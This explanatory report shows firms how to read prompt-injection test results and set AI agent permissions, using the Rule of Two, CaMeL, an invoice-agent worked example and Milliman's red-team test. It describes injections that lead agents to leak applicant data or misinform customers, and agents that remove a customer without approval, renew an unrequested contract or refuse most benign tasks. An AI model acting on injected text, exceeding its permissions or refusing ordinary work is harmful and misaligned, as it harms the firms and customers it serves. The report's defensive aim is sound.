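A similar gap affects old versions of ordinary software. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), by the security company Chainguard, describes flaws that developers had already fixed in the latest version, sometimes years ago, without filing an entry in the CVE catalogue. Scanners that rely on the catalogue don't report these flaws, so people keep using the old versions. Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source software, so it has an interest in the problem. It says it has collected more than 40,000 findings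 and produced over 2,000 patches, and that disclosing the flaws responsibly is harder than writing the patches.

When a laboratory trains its newest model to resist a kind of attack, a firm that still uses an older model gets no benefit. The firm may have good reasons not to switch, because a new model can behave differently and the firm would have to test its agent again. If the firm uses a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the maker can't update it. Since most weaknesses in models get no CVE entry, the firm may never learn that the newer model fixes something that matters to it.

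### Which repairs arrive in time

Makers can repair a specific flaw in a hosted AI product about as fast as attackers could use it, provided that the right people see the report. In three of the four OpenAI cases, the repair took two weeks or less, and customers had nothing to install. The fourth, ShadowLeak, may have taken longer. A complicated flaw in a hosted product can take months to repair, as EchoLeak did. Microsoft seems to have avoided harm from it mainly because no attacker found it in that time.

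When customers install software themselves, repairs generally reach some of them too late. The developers may write a patch within days, but they first have to work through a growing backlog of reports, and each customer then has to install the patch without breaking anything. When attackers need only about a day to exploit a flaw, many customers will not have the patch in time. An office agent that runs on a firm's own machines has this problem even if its model is hosted elsewhere.

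Prompt injection is the hardest flaw to repair quickly. A model's maker can probably block a known wording within hours, but an attacker with an automated tool can try hundreds of new ones in that time. Retraining the model against a whole kind of attack takes longer and leaves some attacks working, and nobody has a complete repair for the underlying weakness. The only quick response that doesn't depend on the wording is to remove the permission the attack needs, which the firm using the model can do itself on the day it gets the test report.

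## How should test results decide what an AI agent is allowed to do?

After testing an agent, a firm can also launch it with fewer permissions instead of approving or rejecting it outright. The firm can decide separately whether the agent may read outside email, open client files, send messages or pay bills. If one hostile email in 500 misleads the agent, that may be acceptable for drafting replies that an employee reads before sending, but far too risky for paying invoices.

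OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. For an office agent that can email anyone, that might be leaking every client file. Requiring an employee to approve each outgoing message makes the maximum effect much smaller, but OpenAI warns that the agent could still read sensitive records or disclose them by another route that doesn't need approval.

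### Questions to ask about a test report

A buyer who wants to use a test report to set permissions needs to know more than the attack success rate.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What could the attacker see and change? | An outsider who has practised on the same product is more dangerous than one who sends emails blindly |
| How many attempts did the attacker make at each goal? | A low rate per attempt can hide a high chance that one of many succeeds |
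| Did the attacker adapt to this agent? | A static test mostly measures resistance to old attacks |
| Which version did the testers attack? | A new model, tool or setting can change the result |
| Which safeguards were on? | The buyer may not have the same ones |
| How did the testers judge success? | An agent's reply is weaker evidence than the application's records |
| How many ordinary tasks did the agent fail or refuse? | An agent that refuses everything is secure but useless |

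In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in simulated workplaces. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time without any added defence, but the model refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. If so, it might refuse less in a real office. A buyer could find out by giving the agent a week of the firm's own routine work.

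GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the same test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks more than the model's security, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large competitions.

A buyer should also check that each attack could have worked. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of four defences which recommends that testers report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the agent had the tools to carry it out. If the test copy had no email tool, its failure to send a file to a stranger is not evidence of security. The same study reported how much results varied between runs and how well agents completed their ordinary tasks under attack. An agent that stops work whenever it sees hostile text might protect the firm's money, but anyone could then delay the firm's invoices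 by sending one that contains such text.

Test results are more useful for refusing an AI agent a permission than for granting one, because passing a test doesn't reliably show that the agent is secure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests. It says such weaknesses make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This seems too pessimistic about tests of simple controls, such as a payment limit, but about right for tests of the model itself.

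### A worked example: the invoice agent

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm is considering an agent that reads invoices from its inbox, matches them with purchase orders and pays suppliers. In testing, four of 1,000 attacks led to a fraudulent payment, a success rate of 0.4%. The firm expects 200 attacks a year and a loss of $50,000 from each one that succeeds.

The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or about 55%. The expected loss is 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 a year. If a person approves each payment and stops 90% of the fraudulent ones, the expected loss falls to $4,000, and the chance of at least one success falls to about 8%.

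The firm also has to consider what the agent saves. Suppose it saves $60,000 a year in staff time if it pays invoices without approval, and $50,000 if somebody has to approve each payment. If it only matches invoices with purchase orders and staff make all the payments, it saves $25,000, and an attacker cannot use it to move money.

The true success rate might be ten times the measured one, because attackers may be better than the testers. CAISI's new attacks succeeded about seven times as often as the best existing one, and measured rates for Claude Opus 4.5 varied about ninefold. Chance alone probably wouldn't explain a tenfold error, since four successes in 1,000 attempts, a measured rate of 0.4%, are consistent with true rates from about 0.1% to 1%.

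| What the agent may do | Saving | Expected loss at 0.4% | Net benefit at 0.4% | Expected loss at 4% | Net benefit at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay alone | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 | −$340,000 |
| Pay after approval | $50,000 | $4,000 | $46,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Match invoices only | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

Letting the agent pay without approval looks profitable at the measured rate but is disastrous at the higher one. Requiring approval before each payment is the best choice at the measured rate and still worthwhile at the higher one, although limiting the agent to matching would be better at that rate. A firm that doubts its test should either require approval or limit the agent to matching.

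The firm can make this decision without knowing the exact success rate. Paying without approval is better than paying after approval only if the true rate is below about 0.11%. To show that, testers would need roughly 2,700 attempts without a success, and they have already had four successes in 1,000. Payment after approval is better than matching alone as long as the true rate is below 2.5%, about six times the measured rate. The main uncertainty is therefore whether a skilled attacker could succeed six times as often as the testers, and the firm could pay for a second test to find out.

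Averages are a poor guide to rare, very large losses. Suppose one in 100 successful attacks redirected a $2 million payment. This would add only about $16,000 to the expected yearly loss, so letting the agent make payments on its own would still look slightly profitable at the measured rate. But if the firm had $500,000 in reserve, one such loss would ruin it, and the chance of that would be about 0.8% a year, or almost 8% over ten years.

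The firm can deal with this by capping the loss. For example, the bank could reject any payment over $5,000 by the agent, and block all its payments once they reach $20,000 in a week. The weekly limit matters because an attacker could otherwise get the agent to make many small payments. If the firm checks its account every week and suspends the agent after a fraud, it should lose no more than about $20,000, however wrong the test was.

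The damage from leaked confidential data is harder to cap, because a single contract may cause most of it and the firm can't undo the leak. The firm can still limit how many clients' files the agent can open for one task.

### Safeguards that hold when the model is fooled

The bank's limit works because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system enforces the threshold. A second model that reviews the agent's actions can help spot problems, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

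A spending limit can't ensure that a payment is appropriate. In one of OpenAI's examples, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. The supplier and amount are acceptable, but the renewal would commit the firm to a new contract that nobody requested. To prevent this, the firm would need another rule, such as allowing payments only against an existing purchase order.

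**The Rule of Two.** Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple way to spot dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be hostile.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The office agent from the earlier examples has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, opens client files and sends messages. The firm could let it read emails only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require approval for messages to anyone outside a trusted list. The last option probably fits an office best. The first would make the agent much less useful, and would fail if a criminal broke into a client's mailbox.

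Meta says an agent can sometimes safely change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems.

Following the rule doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Meta doesn't intend it to cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Both can still be expensive. For example, if a hostile email makes the agent report that a supplier has a new bank account, an employee may pay the wrong person even though the agent sent nothing. An agent that saves hostile text to memory can also carry it into a later session that seems to satisfy the rule.

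In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a stricter design called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but not the emails or files, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and checks each action against the firm's rules before carrying it out.

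Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send the latest contract to the client who requested it this morning. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the client's address, finds the contract and sends it. A hostile sentence in the email can't add a step that deletes the client's files. It might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the firm also needs a rule that contracts go only to addresses on its client list.

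In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents worked together on each task. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The success rate fell most for the models that were most vulnerable without CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a messaging agent to send an employee a summary of job applicants. The summary contained a hidden instruction from the database, which the messaging agent treated as part of its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The system was vulnerable even though each agent was secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues then changed the design so that agents pass instructions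 and untrusted data separately, and no attack succeeded.

CaMeL substantially reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, although Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller reduction with the strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when an email or file required one.

The design reduced performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to such agents, which kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The planner had to allow for whatever might appear on the screen, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Attackers could still steer the agent into a branch already in the plan. For example, a fake cookie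 notice could lead it to click through to a malicious website.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that benchmarks make fixed plans look more practical than they are. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way, whereas real work often involves missing files and unexpected errors. They propose letting the plan change, with a separate check on each change and a person to settle ambiguous cases. This would make agents more useful, but hostile text could again influence the plan. They consider telling harmless changes from malicious ones the central research problem.

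A fixed plan therefore seems well suited to an invoice agent, which does much the same thing every day. It suits a general office assistant less well, because employees will ask for things nobody can plan in advance.

Human approval is the easiest safeguard to add, but reviewers get tired. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. There is little published evidence on how often this happens with AI agents, so the worked example's assumption that reviewers stop 90% of fraudulent payments could easily be too high. If they stopped only half, the expected loss with approval would rise from $4,000 to $20,000 at the measured success rate, and from $40,000 to $200,000 at the higher one.

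Reviewers would find it hard to stay alert if they had to approve every payment. At the measured rate, only about one in 12,500 of the invoice agent's payments would be fraudulent, so if it made 10,000 a year, a careful reviewer might see no fraud for more than a year. Suppose the firm required approval only for payments involving new suppliers, changed bank details or large amounts, and these came to 400 a year. If these included all the fraudulent ones, one in 500 would be fraudulent, and the reviewer would have much more time for each. The firm could also measure how often its reviewers catch fraud by planting harmless fake invoices.

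The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. OpenAI adds that reviewers should see an action's proposed effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a payment, these details should come from the payment system rather than the agent, because an agent that has been fooled may describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

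### A staged launch

The Australian guidance recommends giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, expanding both gradually, and reducing them after failures. The table shows how the invented firm might do this with its invoice agent.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm should see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Read invoices and recommend payments, which staff make as before | Few wrong recommendations, and no serious ones |
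| Limited use | Prepare payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers, each with approval | Limits that hold in a new adversarial test, and reviewers who catch nearly all planted fakes |
| Wider use | Make these payments alone, but only to bank details already on file | A new decision, based on new evidence, for any further permission |

The last stage is less risky than letting the agent pay alone in the worked example, because an attacker can't direct the money to a new account. A dishonest supplier could still get the agent to pay a false invoice, so the weekly limit is still necessary.

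*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing release decisions on how the agent works as well as on its results. For example, a firm could count how often the agent tried to break a rule, including attempts that a control stopped.

Observation is better at revealing ordinary mistakes than weaknesses to attack. At 200 attacks a year, the firm would receive about 17 in a month, and at the measured rate there would be only a 6% chance that any succeeded. A month without a successful attack is therefore no substitute for an adversarial test. But ordinary mistakes can also be serious. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. If the agent had only been making recommendations, someone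 could have caught the mistake before the customer was removed.

The firm should decide before launch what would make it stop the agent. Reasonable conditions include a completed payment that nobody authorised, an attempt to open files unrelated to the task, a failure in the logging system, and news of a serious flaw that the maker has not fixed. Writing these conditions down before launch makes it harder to explain away a warning later, when employees rely on the agent.

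Stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, and that cancelling a credential may not stop work already under way. It recommends practising the response to incidents, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving an agent broad autonomy.

Permissions also need review after launch. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

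OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a different operating environment that could change its impact. If a connected service adds a new action, the firm should block it until somebody has reviewed it. The type of change determines what the firm has to redo:

- A new model can change the attack success rate, so the firm needs a new adversarial test even if all the permissions stay the same.
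- A higher payment limit changes the possible loss but probably not the success rate, so recalculating the loss may be enough.
- A new connector can change both, and testers should try it in combination with the existing tools.
- Removing an approval step exposes the firm to attacks that reviewers used to catch, so earlier results with approval are no longer a good guide.

### Milliman's test of its own agent

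*Securing AI agents* (2026), by the consulting firm Milliman, describes a test of a demonstration agent that the firm had built. The agent was a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, England, that could check the weather, search a hotel database and make bookings. Its main protections were written instructions and a filter that kept conversations on travel.

DeepKeep, an Israeli AI security company, attacked it with an automated tool and human researchers. Much like an ordinary customer, they had only the public interface and no access to the code. They reported nine findings. The agent disclosed booking details of a supposed third party, inserted fake records, changed the structure of its database, and sent enough requests to an outside service to reach that service's limit. Milliman concluded that the protection was "not robust enough for production deployment".

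Two of the nine findings involve adding a column to a database table, so there are fewer than nine separate problems. In another, the agent reported that it had added a free night to a booking, but that doesn't prove the booking changed.

The results are still useful for choosing permissions. A travel assistant doesn't need to change the structure of a database, so its owner could remove that permission. A booking system could reject free nights that no employee had approved, and a limit on requests would protect the outside service. With these changes, Milliman could have fixed several of the worst problems without making the model harder to fool.

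After the test, Milliman tried DeepKeep's own filter on users' messages. It blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, which met the target of less than 10% for both kinds of error. Milliman does not give the number of attacks or say whether anyone adapted them to get past the filter. DeepKeep found the problems and sells the filter, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

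The filter could not have stopped one of Milliman's own attacks, because the hostile text was in a hotel's database entry rather than a user's message. The hotel's owner added a fake official notice to the entry, and the agent then told a later customer that competing hotels were unavailable. Milliman recommends further checks on tool calls and the agent's answers, along with continuous monitoring. These might still miss a false statement that looks like ordinary hotel information, so the firm running the agent would also have to control what hotel owners can write.

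### What governments, the law and insurers ask

In joint guidance, the NSA (2026) and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

This is much stricter than common practice. An agent that opens client contracts or pays invoices would probably not qualify, even with the safeguards described above. A firm might reasonably go further if it has capped its losses and tested the caps, but it should recognise that the agencies advise against taking that risk. The guidance is easier to follow for the most dangerous permissions, because the agencies tell organisations to require human approval before any high-impact action.

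David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may not be right for the task.

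The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

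The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An office agent that summarises email is probably outside these rules, but it might fall under them if the firm let it rank job applicants. An agent's permissions can therefore affect a firm's legal duties as well as its security.

Despite the delay, a firm can still be held responsible under other laws. Milliman cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to honour a discount the chatbot had invented.

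**Standards and insurance.** AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance with testing, developed AIUC-1, a security and safety standard for AI agents. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the approach to car safety, where independent bodies carry out crash tests instead of the manufacturer. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, an agent can get a certificate only after an auditor reviews its code, configuration and logs and it is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The British standards body BSI also offers certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

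Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. The policy covers voice agents used by ElevenLabs' customers, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If 5,000 independent attempts all failed, the success rate for such attacks would be at most about 0.06%. But a buyer would need to know how many failed and whether the attackers adapted.

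Insurance gives someone other than the maker a financial reason to test well, because an insurer that covers insecure agents will pay more claims. This should make testing more reliable over time, though insurers don't yet have many years of claims to learn from. A product's certificate doesn't cover the permissions and connectors that a customer adds, and some connectors change more often than the certification standard does.

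A firm that buys such a policy should check whether it covers prompt injection, who receives the payment, whether changing the agent's permissions would affect the cover, and the most the policy would pay. If the invoice agent could lose $2 million and the policy paid at most $250,000, the firm would still need a spending limit at the bank.
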